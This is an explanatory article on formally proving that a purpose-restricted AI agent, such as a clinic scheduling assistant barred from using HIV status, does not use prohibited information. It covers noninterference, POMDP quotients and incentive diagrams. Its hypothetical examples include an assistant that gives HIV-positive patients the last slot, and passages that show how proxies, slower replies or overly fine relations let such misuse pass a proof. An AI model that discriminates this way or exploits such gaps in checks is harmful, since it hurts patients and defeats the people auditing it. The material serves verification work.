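# Proving that a purpose-restricted AI agent does not use prohibited information

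## What noninterference means and why purpose makes it harder

A purpose restriction is a rule about which information an agent may use for which aim. The agent may hold the information and pursue the aim, but it may not use the information for that aim. Such rules appear in privacy policies and laws, and they can bind a computer system as well as a person or an organisation. Noninterference, a property from computer security, gives "does not use" an exact meaning: if only the forbidden information changes, the agent's actions stay the same.

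For example, a clinic might use an AI agent to schedule appointments. When a patient writes in, the agent reads the patient's record and the calendar, then offers a time. It needs the record because the length of a visit depends on why the patient is coming in. The clinic prohibits the agent from using HIV status to choose slots, so the HIV field is the prohibited information. The offered slot is the visible action, the output that someone checking the rule would compare.

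Human staff have done what this rule forbids. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2013 press release *Justice Department Reaches Settlement with Virginia Dental Office to Stop HIV Discrimination* describes a dental practice that required a patient with HIV to take the last appointment of the day for all future visits. The department found no lawful reason for this, and the practice paid $7,000 to the patient and $3,000 in civil penalties. The department's *United States Settles Claim Against New York Dermatology Practice* describes a similar case from 2024, in which a dermatologist told an HIV-positive man booked for skin cancer surgery to wait until every other patient had left or come back another day. That practice settled for $15,000 without admitting liability. Both cases arose under disability discrimination law, not privacy law, but the clinic's rule should exclude this kind of conduct.

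Suppose the clinic's assistant follows the dental practice's custom for extractions only. In each pair of runs below, the calendar, the patient's message and the rest of the record are identical.

| Pair | Visit | HIV field | Slot offered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cleaning | Negative | 10:00 | |
| 1 | Cleaning | Positive | 10:00 | Pass |
| 2 | Extraction | Negative | 10:00 | |
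| 2 | Extraction | Positive | 16:30, last of the day | Fail |

One failing pair settles the matter. This assistant does not have noninterference, however many cleanings it books even-handedly.

### The definition

Goguen and Meseguer (1982) first defined noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models*, with a computer shared by several users in mind. One group of users does not interfere with another if the first group's commands do not affect what the second group can see. Their model is a deterministic state machine, so the same commands from the same starting state always give the same result. The machine has a current state, a rule for how each user's command changes the state, and a rule for what each user sees in each state.

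Write *w* for a sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who gave it. Write purge(*w*) for the same sequence with every command from group *G* deleted, and out(*w*, *u*) for what user *u* sees after the machine has run *w*. Then *G* does not interfere with a second group *G′* if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G′*,

out(*w*, *u*) = out(purge(*w*), *u*)

In the clinic, *G* could be the laboratory link that writes HIV results into records, and *G′* could be the patients who receive offers. Noninterference then requires that the assistant make the same offers when it is run again with every HIV entry deleted from the history.

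The table compares two full runs, while the formula compares one run with its purged copy. Van der Meyden (2007) points out in *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* that the two conditions are equivalent. If each run matches its purged copy, then two runs with the same purged copy match each other. Conversely, if any two runs with the same purged copy match, then each run matches its own purged copy, because purging that copy again leaves it unchanged.

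Deleting an entry is slightly different from changing its value. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) compares input sequences of equal length that differ only in their sensitive content. Under this version, the assistant may react to the arrival of an HIV result, for example by offering a follow-up visit to everyone who has been tested, as long as it reacts the same way to positive and negative results. Goguen and Meseguer's version forbids even that. For a rule about one field in a record, the 2013 version is usually closer to what people mean. From here on, "noninterference" means that two runs whose inputs differ only in prohibited information produce the same visible actions. Whoever writes the rule must still decide whether a blank field counts as another value.

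Under this definition, a system uses information if that information affects its outputs. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) makes this idea exact by proving that a system has interference if and only if the sensitive inputs can have a causal effect on the outputs in question while all other inputs stay fixed.

### Why one log cannot establish it

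Suppose the clinic's log shows that a patient with HIV asked for an extraction and was offered 16:30. The assistant may have chosen a later time because of the HIV field, or 16:30 may have been the only opening. The log can't be used to tell which, because the property also depends on what the assistant would have offered the same patient on the same day if only the HIV field had been different, and that second run never happens in the clinic's normal operation.

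*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace as the record of one execution and a hyperproperty as a property of the whole set of traces a system can produce. Access control is a property of single traces, so an auditor can pass or fail a log by checking each operation against the requester's rights, without looking at any other log. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system can produce.

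Two finite logs, like the second pair in the table, are enough to refute the two-run property, but establishing it requires accounting for every pair. If a record holds thirty yes-or-no fields besides the HIV field, there are about a billion pairs to compare, even if the calendar and the patient's message stay fixed. The main reason to want a proof is that it can cover all the pairs at once.

A design can be proved secure and still allow a program that leaks. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, without specifying which. The set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is, so the system is secure under a definition that considers only which outputs are possible. A programmer could then implement it as a version that always outputs the secret. The original design allows everything this version does, yet the version reveals the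 secret every time. "Offer any free slot" has the same problem, because an assistant can follow it exactly while giving patients with HIV the last slots of the day. The two-run definition rules out the loose design from the start, because two matching runs of it can end in different slots.

### Access, use and disclosure

Withholding the HIV field is the simplest way to stop the assistant using it, but this is often impractical. In Tschantz and colleagues' 2013 example, an advertising network is not allowed to use a visitor's gender to choose advertisements, but its database returns gender as part of a larger record that the network needs for other reasons. The clinic's assistant is in the same position if it also sends patients instructions for their treatment. It then has access to the field, so we still have to determine whether it uses the field for a prohibited purpose.

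HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health information, defines access, disclosure and use separately. Its security rules define access as the ability or means to read, write, modify or communicate data (*§ 164.302 Applicability*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). Disclosure is the release of information in any manner outside the entity that holds it (*§ 160.103 Definitions*, eCFR). Use is a broad term for what happens to information inside that entity, including sharing, applying, examining and analysing it (*HIPAA Regulations*, a reprint of the rules by the law firm Bricker Graydon).

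"Use" under HIPAA therefore differs from use as noninterference defines it. An assistant that examines a patient's HIV field and then ignores it when offering slots satisfies noninterference for those slots, but it has "used" the field in HIPAA's sense. An assistant can also disclose the patient's status while satisfying noninterference for slots, for example by including it in a message to an outside courier. A proof that compares only slots would miss this disclosure because the message is not among the visible actions it covers.

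### What purpose adds

The formula above means that certain information makes no difference to certain outputs, but it has no term for purpose. The clinic's rule is narrower, since the assistant may let HIV status affect its treatment instructions but not its choice of slots. Someone therefore has to specify which actions are for which purpose, and this is harder than it looks.

Most software for enforcing such rules treats a purpose as a label with no defined meaning. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) argues that this makes the label's interpretation arbitrary. If a company collects email addresses for "communication", the label covers both billing and marketing, though most customers would have accepted only billing.

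*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) proposes that an action is for a purpose if the agent selected it while planning to achieve that purpose. In the paper's example, a hospital physician forwards a patient's record, including an X-ray, to a private practice that the physician also owns. The physician says this was for diagnosis, but an auditor suspects it was for profit, and the log would look the same either way. Under the proposed definition, a test can be for diagnosis even if it fails, and so can a referral to one of two equally good specialists, even though neither referral was strictly necessary. But if the X-ray had already made the problem clear, the transfer was not for diagnosis, because the physician could have left it out of the plan and still reached the diagnosis. An auditor cannot see the planning, and so can be sure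 of a violation only when no permitted purpose could have led to the action.

Purpose restrictions come in two forms. A "not for" restriction forbids using information for a particular purpose. For example, Yahoo promised not to use the content of stored Yahoo Mail messages for marketing. An "only for" restriction forbids using information for any purpose that isn't listed. For example, HIPAA lets healthcare providers use a patient's health information without written authorisation only for listed purposes, such as treatment and payment.

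The form of the restriction matters in the clinic. Suppose the assistant offers a patient a morning slot because the patient's HIV treatment calls for a blood sample that has to reach the laboratory before noon. A rule that the information is "not for choosing slots" forbids this, while a rule that it is "only for treatment" arguably allows it.

Tschantz and colleagues (2013) describe two ways to obey each form of restriction. An agent obeys a "not for" restriction by pursuing the purpose without using the information, or by not pursuing the purpose at all. It obeys an "only for" restriction by acting for the listed purpose, in which case it may use the information freely, or by not using the information while it does anything else. Compliance with a "not for" restriction is usually easier to prove. The clinic can list the actions the assistant takes to choose slots and show noninterference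 for those. For an "only for" restriction, the proof has to cover everything the assistant does for any other purpose. That list is open-ended in general, though in healthcare it may be short enough to work through.

### Agents that plan

If purpose lies in planning, a proof about purpose requires a model of a planner. Here, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue an aim. The reward is a number that measures how well an action serves the purpose in a given situation. A number works better than a yes or no because many purposes, such as marketing, are never finished. For the clinic, the reward might be high for a slot that suits the visit and the patient, and zero for one the patient turns down.

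The agent does not see the whole situation. It receives observations, such as a message or a record, and these may be incomplete or out of date. From them it forms beliefs, a probability for each situation it might be in. Its strategy is its rule for choosing an action given those beliefs. (Most of the planning literature says "policy", which invites confusion with privacy policies.)

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, combines these pieces in one mathematical model. It lists the possible situations, actions and observations. It also gives the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, the probability of each observation, and the reward. A discount makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action. The agent updates its beliefs after every observation and looks for the strategy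 with the highest expected total reward.

Tschantz and colleagues' 2011 work used a simpler model in which the agent sees its situation directly. That model could express rules about actions, but not what the agent knows. In a POMDP the observations are explicit, so using the HIV field means treating two observations differently when they differ only in that field. Merging such observations gives the quotient POMDP, in which the agent must plan as if it could not tell them apart.

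Many agents do not plan this way. An assistant built on a language model, for example, may have no explicit reward. Noninterference still applies to it because the definition refers only to inputs and outputs, but agents that choose at random or sometimes fail to answer require adjusted versions of the definition.

### What a proof consists of

Any proof of noninterference has a model of the agent, a statement of the property, an argument that the model satisfies it, and assumptions that connect the model to the real system. Goguen and Meseguer divided the work into four similar steps: finding out what a community needs, expressing the need as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and verifying that the model meets the requirement. They wrote that only the last step is purely mathematical.

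The clinic's assistant might be modeled as a function that takes the message, the calendar, the record and the assistant's memory, and returns a slot and an updated memory. The argument could then use induction on two runs that start with matching memories. If each step gives both runs the same slot and leaves their memories matching, the runs will return the same slots throughout.

An outsider should examine the proof's assumptions most closely. The running software has to behave as the model does, which is why Goguen and Meseguer wanted the code checked against the design as well as the design against the requirement. The list of visible actions also has to be complete. If the assistant replies more slowly to patients with HIV, a proof about slots doesn't rule that out. Goguen and Meseguer also set aside inference from information that the agent may lawfully see. If the assistant gives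 the last slot to everyone whose medication list includes antiretroviral drugs, changing only the HIV field leaves that list as it was, so both runs end in the same slot and the assistant passes. The medication list is then a proxy, meaning permitted information that stands in for prohibited information.

Someone who has to prove the property, or judge another person's proof, therefore starts by stating the restriction precisely enough that the statement could be shown to be wrong. The proof comes next, and its method depends on whether the agent is a planner, a finished program or a language model with software around it. Most real agents then need exceptions, such as the morning blood sample, and each exception needs a limit. The remaining steps are to audit what the agent actually does, check the assumptions, and finally compare the proved property with what the law requires.

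## Writing the restriction down as mathematics

Stating a purpose restriction exactly requires defining when an action is for a purpose, and then what it means to pursue that purpose while ignoring certain information. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) tested their 2011 definition of purpose on survey participants. In 2013, Tschantz and colleagues extended that definition to the use of information.

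### Purpose as part of a plan

Under the 2011 definition, called the planning account, an action's purpose depends on the plan behind it. Earlier methods mostly relied on labels or outcomes. In *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, Byun, Bertino and Li attach one or more intended purposes to each item of data, and a user gets the item if the purpose of the user's role matches. Tschantz and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide which purposes belong to which role, and that a user in a matching role can then use the data for something else.

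Tschantz and colleagues find that most earlier formal work takes the outcome view, under which an action is for a purpose if it achieves or furthers that purpose. Whether someone obeys a rule then depends partly on luck. If a rule allows a test only for treatment, a physician who orders a sensible test breaks the rule when the test turns out not to help the patient. A physician who orders the test purely for profit obeys the rule if the patient happens to benefit.

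In 2012, the researchers assigned numbers to the case of the physician with a private X-ray practice. In their model, an X-ray allows an immediate diagnosis with probability 0.9. Otherwise the physician sends the record to the private practice, whose test leads to a diagnosis with probability 0.8. A diagnosis earns a reward of 12, and every other action earns zero. If the X-ray makes the problem clear, sending the record first only delays the reward, and the discount factor γ reduces it from 12 to 12γ. An optimal plan for treatment therefore includes the referral if and only if the X-ray leaves the problem unclear.

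Discounting does not exclude every pointless action. After the diagnosis, sending the record again adds no reward and delays none, so a strategy that keeps sending it has the same total reward as one that doesn't. The 2012 model therefore adds a "stop" action worth zero and excludes any strategy that takes another action when that action is worth no more than stopping.

### The questionnaire

To find out whether people understand "purpose" this way, Tschantz and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 50 cents each. Every participant read a hospital policy under which staff share a patient's record with an outside specialist only for the purpose of treating that patient, and then read four short scenarios in random order. In each scenario, a case worker makes a plan that includes sharing a record with a specialist.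 The plan's only goal is either to treat the patient or to cut the hospital's costs, and the specialist's treatment either succeeds or fails.

For each scenario, participants said whether the case worker had obeyed the policy and answered two factual questions. The researchers excluded anyone who got more than one of the eight factual questions wrong, which left 187 of 207 completed questionnaires.

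| Case worker's goal | Treatment | "Obeyed" | "Did not obey" | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat the patient | Succeeded | 182 (97%) | 3 (2%) | 2 (1%) |
| Treat the patient | Failed | 177 (95%) | 8 (4%) | 2 (1%) |
| Cut costs | Succeeded | 45 (24%) | 133 (71%) | 9 (5%) |
| Cut costs | Failed | 31 (17%) | 147 (79%) | 9 (5%) |

The planning and outcome accounts make different predictions when the result does not match the goal. If the case worker aimed at treatment and the treatment failed, the outcome account implies a violation, but 95% of participants thought the case worker had obeyed. If the case worker aimed to cut costs and the treatment succeeded, the outcome account implies obedience, but 71% thought the case worker had not obeyed. Outcomes did have some influence. In the cost-cutting scenarios, 24% of participants answered "obeyed" when the treatment succeeded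 and 17% when it failed, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.03).

This is strong evidence against the outcome account, but its support for the planning account is narrower. The scenarios stated the case worker's only goal, which the researchers acknowledge may have led participants to think about plans when they otherwise would not have. Participants also judged just one "only for" rule, applied to a human employee who shares a whole record. The questionnaire did not cover "not for" rules, software agents or the use of a single field within a record.

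### From actions to information

Tschantz and colleagues moved to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in 2013 to cover information as well as actions. They added the principle that if an agent uses information to select an action, it uses the information for that action's purpose. They argue for this principle from their account of actions rather than from a new survey.

The example is an advertising network that may not use a visitor's gender for marketing. The network chooses among three advertisements and can first look the visitor up in its database. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a list of seven items, ⟨Q, A, τ, ρ, O, ν, γ⟩.

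| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q | The possible states of the environment | The visitor's gender, the database's gender entry (female, male or blank), and the ad already shown, if any: 24 states |
| A | The possible actions | lookup, ad1, ad2, ad3 |
| τ(q, a) | The probability of each next state after action a in state q | Showing the first ad changes which ad the visitor has seen; lookup changes nothing |
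| ρ(q, a) | The reward for action a in state q | 9, 7, 3 or 0, as explained below |
| O | The possible observations | The database entry and the ad already shown: 12 observations |
| ν(a, q′) | The probability of each observation when action a has led to state q′ | lookup reveals the database entry |
| γ | The discount, at least 0 and below 1 | 0.9 |

The reward function ρ represents the purpose. In this example, ρ measures how well an advertisement works, for instance by how often visitors click on it. Showing ad1 earns 9 if the visitor is a woman and 3 if the visitor is a man. Showing ad3 earns 3 for a woman and 9 for a man, and ad2 earns 7 for either. Looking the visitor up earns nothing, and neither does showing a second advertisement.

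The network can't see the visitor's gender directly, so it relies on its beliefs β. Suppose it takes action a and observes o. Its new probability for state q′ is

β′(q′) = ν(a, q′)(o) × Σ_q β(q) τ(q, a)(q′) ÷ *K*

The sum is the probability, before the observation, that the action leads to q′. The factor ν(a, q′)(o) is the probability of observing o if the action leads to q′. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by *K*, the same product added up over all possible next states, so that the new probabilities sum to one.

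The value of holding beliefs β and following a strategy σ is the expected reward from the strategy's next action, σ(β), plus γ times the expected value of the beliefs that follow:

V(σ, β) = R(β, σ(β)) + γ Σ_o N(β, σ(β))(o) × V(σ, β_o)

Here R is the expected immediate reward, N gives the probability of each observation o, and β_o is the set of beliefs after observing o. A strategy is optimal if no other strategy has a higher value under any beliefs.

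### Merging observations

Whoever writes the restriction first defines the indistinguishability relation ≡, so that o₁ ≡ o₂ whenever the two observations differ only in prohibited information. This relation sorts the observations into classes. The symbol [o] denotes the class that contains o, and the quotient O/≡ is the set of all classes.

The quotient POMDP, m/≡, replaces individual observations with these classes. The probability of observing a class C is the sum of the probabilities of its members:

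(ν/≡)(a, q′)(C) = Σ_{o in C} ν(a, q′)(o)

The full quotient is therefore ⟨Q, A, τ, ρ, O/≡, ν/≡, γ⟩. Every observation belongs to exactly one class, so the new probabilities still sum to one and the result is an ordinary POMDP.

The states, actions and rewards do not change. The network still aims to show the most effective advertisement, and its model still includes the fact that ad1 works better with women. But it has to plan as if a lookup could not reveal which visitors are women.

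Proposition 2 in the 2013 report shows that the quotient produces exactly this kind of ignorance. When the agent observes o, its updated probability for state q′ under m/≡ equals

Pr[next state is q′ | observation lies in [o], action a, beliefs β]

The proof replaces ν with ν/≡ in the belief formula. The first factor becomes the sum of ν(a, q′)(o₁) over all o₁ in [o], which is the probability of seeing a member of the class if the next state is q′. The other factor, the probability of reaching q′, does not change. Their product, divided by the total probability of seeing the class, is the probability that Bayes' rule gives q′ when the agent learns only that its observation is in [o].

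Suppose the network believes that a visitor is equally likely to be a woman or a man, and the database entry is "female". In the original model, the network becomes certain that the visitor is a woman, because it treats its database as accurate. Suppose instead that ≡ puts "female", "male" and blank in one class. Every visitor produces an observation in that class, so seeing only the class gives no evidence of the visitor's gender, and the network's beliefs stay at one half.

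### What the restriction costs

Assume that the database has a correct entry for every visitor and that the network has not yet shown this visitor an advertisement. The expected rewards are as follows.

| Plan | Without the restriction | Under the quotient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show ad1 or ad3 at once | (9 + 3) ÷ 2 = 6 | 6 |
| Show ad2 at once | 7 | 7 |
| Look up, then show the best ad | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 |

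Without the restriction, the network should look up the visitor's gender and choose an ad based on it. Under the quotient, a lookup only causes delay, so the network should show ad2 at once. The restriction lowers the network's payoff by 1.1 per visitor, from 8.1 to 7.

The figure of 8.1 depends on how complete the database is. If it has entries for a share *p* of visitors, equally often for women and men, looking up first is worth 0.9 × (9*p* + 7(1 − *p*)), or 6.3 + 1.8*p*. That is more than 7 only if *p* is above 7/18, about 39%. Tschantz and colleagues state that the network's best plan is to look up first, but they do not specify *p*, and this is true only if the database is reasonably complete.

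Which ad obeys the restriction also depends on the network's beliefs about its visitors as a group. If it believes more than two-thirds of them are women, ad1 has the highest expected reward even when the network knows nothing about the individual, so showing ad1 to everyone obeys the restriction. The quotient removes the individual's database entry from the decision but leaves in general knowledge about the audience.

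### Hiding the value or hiding the blank

The calculation above puts "female", "male" and blank in a single class, so the network can't act on whether the entry exists. Tschantz and colleagues also consider a finer relation that merges "female" with "male" but keeps blank separate. This suits a rule that prohibits using the recorded gender but allows the network to act on whether the entry exists.

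If blanks are equally common among women and men, the two relations lead to the same advertisement. But suppose the database has entries for 90% of men and only 10% of women, with equal numbers of each among the visitors. A blank then means a 90% chance that the visitor is a woman. Under the finer relation, the network's best plan is to look the visitor up, then show ad1 if the entry is blank and ad3 if it isn't. This plan is worth 0.9 × 8.4 = 7.56, compared with 7 for showing ad2 to everyone. If the database had entries for all men and no women, the network would recover the full 8.1 despite the restriction.

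The clinic has the same choice about blank HIV fields. If it mostly tests patients it considers at risk, whether a patient has a result is itself informative. The safer default is to merge blanks as well, unless the assistant specifically needs to know that a result exists.

### Two definitions of obedience

With the quotient in place, Tschantz and colleagues give two definitions of what it means to pursue the purpose without using the prohibited information.

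- **Cognitive:** the agent selects its strategy by optimising m/≡.
- **Behaviourist:** the agent's recorded actions match what some optimal strategy for m/≡ would have done, given the same initial beliefs and observations.

The cognitive definition follows the planning account directly, since it concerns how the agent chose. It also implies noninterference, as the next section shows. But an outsider usually can't check it. For example, a network that shows ad2 because the advertiser pays it a kickback leaves the same log as one that planned without using gender.

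The behaviourist definition needs no access to the agent's reasoning. An auditor may also be content with the right actions for the wrong reasons, because the reasons have no further effect on anyone. Some of the questionnaire's participants seem to have thought similarly, writing that sharing the record was for treatment because a case worker planning for treatment would have done the same. This may explain some of the "obeyed" answers in the cost-cutting scenarios, but Tschantz and colleagues could not test it, because those scenarios do not specify whether a plan for treatment would have included sharing the record.

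The main objection to the behaviourist definition is that an agent can satisfy it while using prohibited information to choose between equally good actions. The cognitive definition is therefore the better target for someone building an agent, who can meet it by designing the planner to work only with merged observations. Someone who sees only logs has to use the behaviourist definition.

Both definitions also require the agent to plan well. If half its visitors are women, a network that shows ad1 to everyone earns 6 instead of 7 and so fails both definitions, even though it treats every visitor alike and does not use gender. Tschantz and colleagues (2011) concede that optimality is too high a standard for people, who will not always find the best plan. The same applies to software that solves its planning problem only approximately. Failing either definition is therefore a reason to investigate,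 but it does not by itself prove that the agent used the information.

### Where the written version can go wrong

A proof about m/≡ takes the reward and the relation as given. If either does not match what the rule's authors meant, the proof can be correct but about the wrong restriction.

A wrong reward changes which actions count as serving the purpose. Suppose ad2 really earns 5, but an auditor models it as earning 7. With equal numbers of women and men, the best plan that ignores gender is to show everyone ad1, or everyone ad3, for an average of 6. The auditor would expect ad2 and would wrongly suspect a network that followed this plan. The discount γ also affects which actions serve the purpose. With a complete database, looking up gender is worthwhile only if 9γ > 7, or γ is above about 0.78. Below that, even an unrestricted network would show everyone ad2.

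A calculation in the 2012 report shows how sensitive such judgments can be. Tschantz and colleagues modeled a physician who may read records in a regional database only for treatment. The physician could instead spend the time studying medical literature, which helps with every patient. In one version, each patient in the database had a 1-in-100 chance of being the next to seek care, and the discount factor was 0.9. Reading a patient's record counted as being for treatment only if it improved that patient's care about 99 times as much as studying would. When the researchers lowered the basic reward for treating a patient from 10 to 1, on a scale where studying adds 1, the threshold fell to about 74. The basic reward therefore affects whether opening a record breaks the rule, but a hospital would struggle to measure it precisely.

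The relation ≡ can be too fine, meaning that it separates observations that it should merge. The clinic's records may give a patient's HIV status in the HIV field and again in a referral letter. If ≡ merges only records that differ in the field, two records with different letters stay separate, and the assistant can act on the letter. The proof would still go through. (A medication list that merely suggests the patient's status is a proxy, which a later section takes up.)

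The relation can also be too coarse. If the clinic merged all patient records into one class, the assistant could not use HIV status, but it could not tell a cleaning from an extraction either, so it could not choose a suitable length of visit. An auditor who used the same relation would fault a good assistant for considering the type of visit, which the rule allows.

Comparing the best achievable reward with and without the merging is a quick check for both errors. Merging can never raise this reward, because an agent that sees more can always ignore the extra detail. If the reward doesn't fall, either the prohibited information was useless or the agent can still get it some other way. If the reward falls sharply, ≡ has probably removed information the agent needs.

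### Several purposes at once

A reward function represents one purpose, but most agents have several. In 2011, Tschantz and colleagues considered an agent that pursues its purposes one after another. Yahoo's policy was not to contact children for marketing. Suppose Yahoo renames its games site because the new name is easier to market, then notifies the site's users, including children, so that they can update their bookmarks. The renaming is for marketing, but the notice is for customer service, because Yahoo treats the new name as settled and does not consider marketing again when it decides to send the notice.

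Purposes are harder to separate when the agent weighs them together. In another 2011 example, a traveller from Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture in Washington. Driving to an event earns 2, flying to it earns 1 and missing it earns 0, but there is time to drive to only one. The traveller flies to both, and each host then has to decide which flights to pay for.

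One possible test is whether the traveller would still have taken a flight without the purpose in question. With only one event to attend, the traveller would have driven, so by this test both flights are for both purposes. The organisers of the Washington conference would then have to pay for the traveller's flight to New York, which seems wrong. Planning for one event at a time doesn't explain the flights either, because a traveller who considered New York first would drive there and decline the lecture.

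The usual weighted average of purposes also fails here. If the meeting has weight *w* and the lecture has weight 1 − *w*, flying to both scores at most 1, while driving to the more heavily weighted event scores at least 1, so no choice of weights makes the traveller's decision strictly better. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that the flight to Washington is for the lecture, under the constraint that it must not prevent the traveller from attending the meeting, but they leave the mathematics of such constraints to future work.

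The clinic's morning blood sample is a small example of this problem. The clinic could split the decision into a treatment step that outputs "before noon" and a scheduling step that then picks the slot. By the standard applied in the Yahoo case, the scheduling step does not use HIV status to choose slots. But changing the HIV field can still change the slot, so noninterference fails for the assistant as a whole. Whoever writes the rule must decide whether the scheduling step may act on "before noon" and, if so, state that as an exception.

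## Proving it for an agent that plans from a model

The designer of a planning agent controls the reward it maximises and the observations it plans with. Restricting only the reward, the more obvious way to keep the agent to its purpose, does not stop it from using prohibited information. If the clinic's assistant earned reward only for appointments that suit the visit and the patient, it would have no reason to put patients with HIV last. But it would still use the HIV field whenever that helped it choose better appointments, for instance if HIV status predicted how long visits run.

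### Why a restricted reward is not enough

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines the value of information as the highest expected reward when the agent can see a variable before deciding, minus the highest when it can't. With a complete database and equal numbers of women and men, seeing gender for free would raise the advertising network's best expected reward from 7 to 9, so the value of the information is 2. The delay from a lookup reduces the expected reward by 9(1 − γ), which is only 0.9 when γ = 0.9, so the network looks the visitor up. The two amounts are equal at the threshold found earlier, γ = 7/9. A reward for effective advertising does not distinguish clicks won by using gender from other clicks.

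The value of an observation also depends on what the agent already believes. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) builds a planning method on the fact that an agent can often act well without waiting for the next observation. If the advertising network believes that a visitor is a woman with probability *p*, showing ad1 at once earns 3 + 6*p*. When *p* is above 0.85, this is more than the 8.1 it earns by looking up the visitor's gender first. With such an audience, the network never looks anyone up, and its log contains no use of gender. With the same reward, it would start using gender if its audience became more mixed.

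### Reading incentives off a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of chance variables, a decision and a reward, with arrows from causes to effects. Arrows into the decision come from the variables the agent observes when it decides. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to find out when a reward gives an agent a reason to use a variable. They say there is a response incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal strategy, changing X would change the decision in at least some circumstances.

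Carey, Langlois and colleagues gave an earlier test in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020). A diagram allows a response incentive on X if X affects something the agent observes, the decision affects the reward, and that observation gives information about the reward beyond everything else the agent knows.

The 2021 version starts by deleting the arrow into the decision D from any observation W that cannot add useful information. In symbols, the arrow from W can go if

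W ⊥ U | (Pa ∪ {D}) \ {W}

Here Pa is the set of the agent's observations, and U is the reward that D can affect. The symbol ⊥ means that the decision and the other observations block every path between W and U, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. A known variable blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path point into that variable. Such a variable blocks the path only if it and everything it affects are unknown.

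The second step is to look for a route from X to D that follows the remaining arrows. If there is none, no probabilities or rewards that fit the diagram can create a response incentive on X. If there is one, some probabilities and rewards that fit the diagram make every optimal strategy respond to X.

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, high school affects education, and education affects the grade. The predictor receives the student's gender and high school and is rewarded for accuracy, which depends on the prediction and the grade. Gender affects only the prediction, so its only path to accuracy runs through the prediction. Because the prediction is the agent's decision, it blocks that path, and the test deletes the arrow from gender. The test keeps the arrow from high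 school because high school also affects accuracy through education and the grade. Race can therefore still affect the prediction through high school, so the diagram allows a response incentive on race but not on gender. Removing the predictor's access to high school removes that incentive.

In the advertising example, gender affects both the database entry and the visitor's clicks, and the network sees the entry when it chooses an ad. The path from the entry back to gender and on to clicks is open, so the diagram allows a response incentive on gender.

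When a variable has no response incentive, at least one optimal strategy ignores it, but others may still respond to it, so noninterference is not guaranteed. For example, the university's predictor could use gender to choose between two equally accurate predictions.

The test is stricter about indirect influence than noninterference is. Race is not an input to the predictor, so changing a race field while keeping the high school fixed cannot change the prediction. But changing a student's race in the causal model can change the school, and through it the prediction. A check on the value of information alone would miss this, because race adds nothing useful once the predictor has the school.

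The test also requires the designer to know the causal graph, and it does not measure how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues' version covers a single decision, while a planner usually makes many. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that a test of the value of information is complete for several decisions, provided the agent can always choose the best rule for a later decision without knowing which rules governed its earlier ones. An agent that remembers all its observations and actions meets this condition.

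Forgetful agents are harder to analyse. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes an agent that sees a coin flip, takes a first action, and later has to say how the coin landed without seeing it again. If the agent can see its first action, it can use that action to record the result and always be right. Otherwise it is right half the time. Similarly, deleting the HIV field between steps in the clinic doesn't help if the assistant's earlier actions can carry the same information forward. The paper leaves open whether the best existing test for forgetful agents is complete.

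A more sophisticated change to the reward can remove an agent's incentive to manipulate a variable, but not its incentive to respond to that variable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes an agent that can push a person off a path into a river to take a short cut. With an ordinary reward, the best plan is to push. The modified reward gives no credit for moving the person, so the agent takes the long way round. But it still takes the short cut if the person is already in the river, so its actions depend on the person's position, which noninterference does not allow.

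### Why merged observations are enough

Restricting the observations does work. Tschantz and colleagues proved in 2013 (Theorem 3) that any system implementing a strategy for the quotient POMDP m/≡ has noninterference for ≡.

The theorem covers deterministic systems, which read an observation, update their internal state and output an action. A system implements a strategy σ from initial beliefs β₁ if it takes the actions that σ would take for every possible sequence of observations. Two observation sequences match if they have the same length and the observations in each position are related by ≡. The theorem requires the system to take the same actions on any two matching sequences.

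The proof uses induction on *n* to show that, from any beliefs β, the strategy takes the same actions on two matching sequences of length *n*.

1. **Length zero.** The agent has observed nothing and takes one action, σ(β). Both runs start with the same β, so they take the same action.
2. **One observation longer.** Both runs first take the action σ(β). They then observe *o* and *o′*, where *o* ≡ *o′*. The quotient updates beliefs using only the class of the observation, and [*o*] = [*o′*], so both runs arrive at the same new beliefs β′. The remaining sequences match and have length *n*. By the claim for length *n*, starting from β′, the remaining actions are the same too.

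The claim has to cover every β, because the second step applies it to β′ instead of the original beliefs.

For example, if the network has to look up every visitor, its beliefs stay at one half whether the entry is "female" or "male", so the run ends with ad2 either way.

The proof doesn't depend on the reward or on σ being optimal, so, as Tschantz and colleagues point out, the result holds for any strategy for m/≡. A network that shows everyone ad1 has noninterference, and so does one that keeps looking visitors up and never shows an ad. An approximate planner is therefore enough for noninterference. So is an inaccurate model, because a network that overestimates how well ad2 works makes the same mistake in both runs. Optimality matters only for the separate claim that the agent was pursuing the stated purpose.

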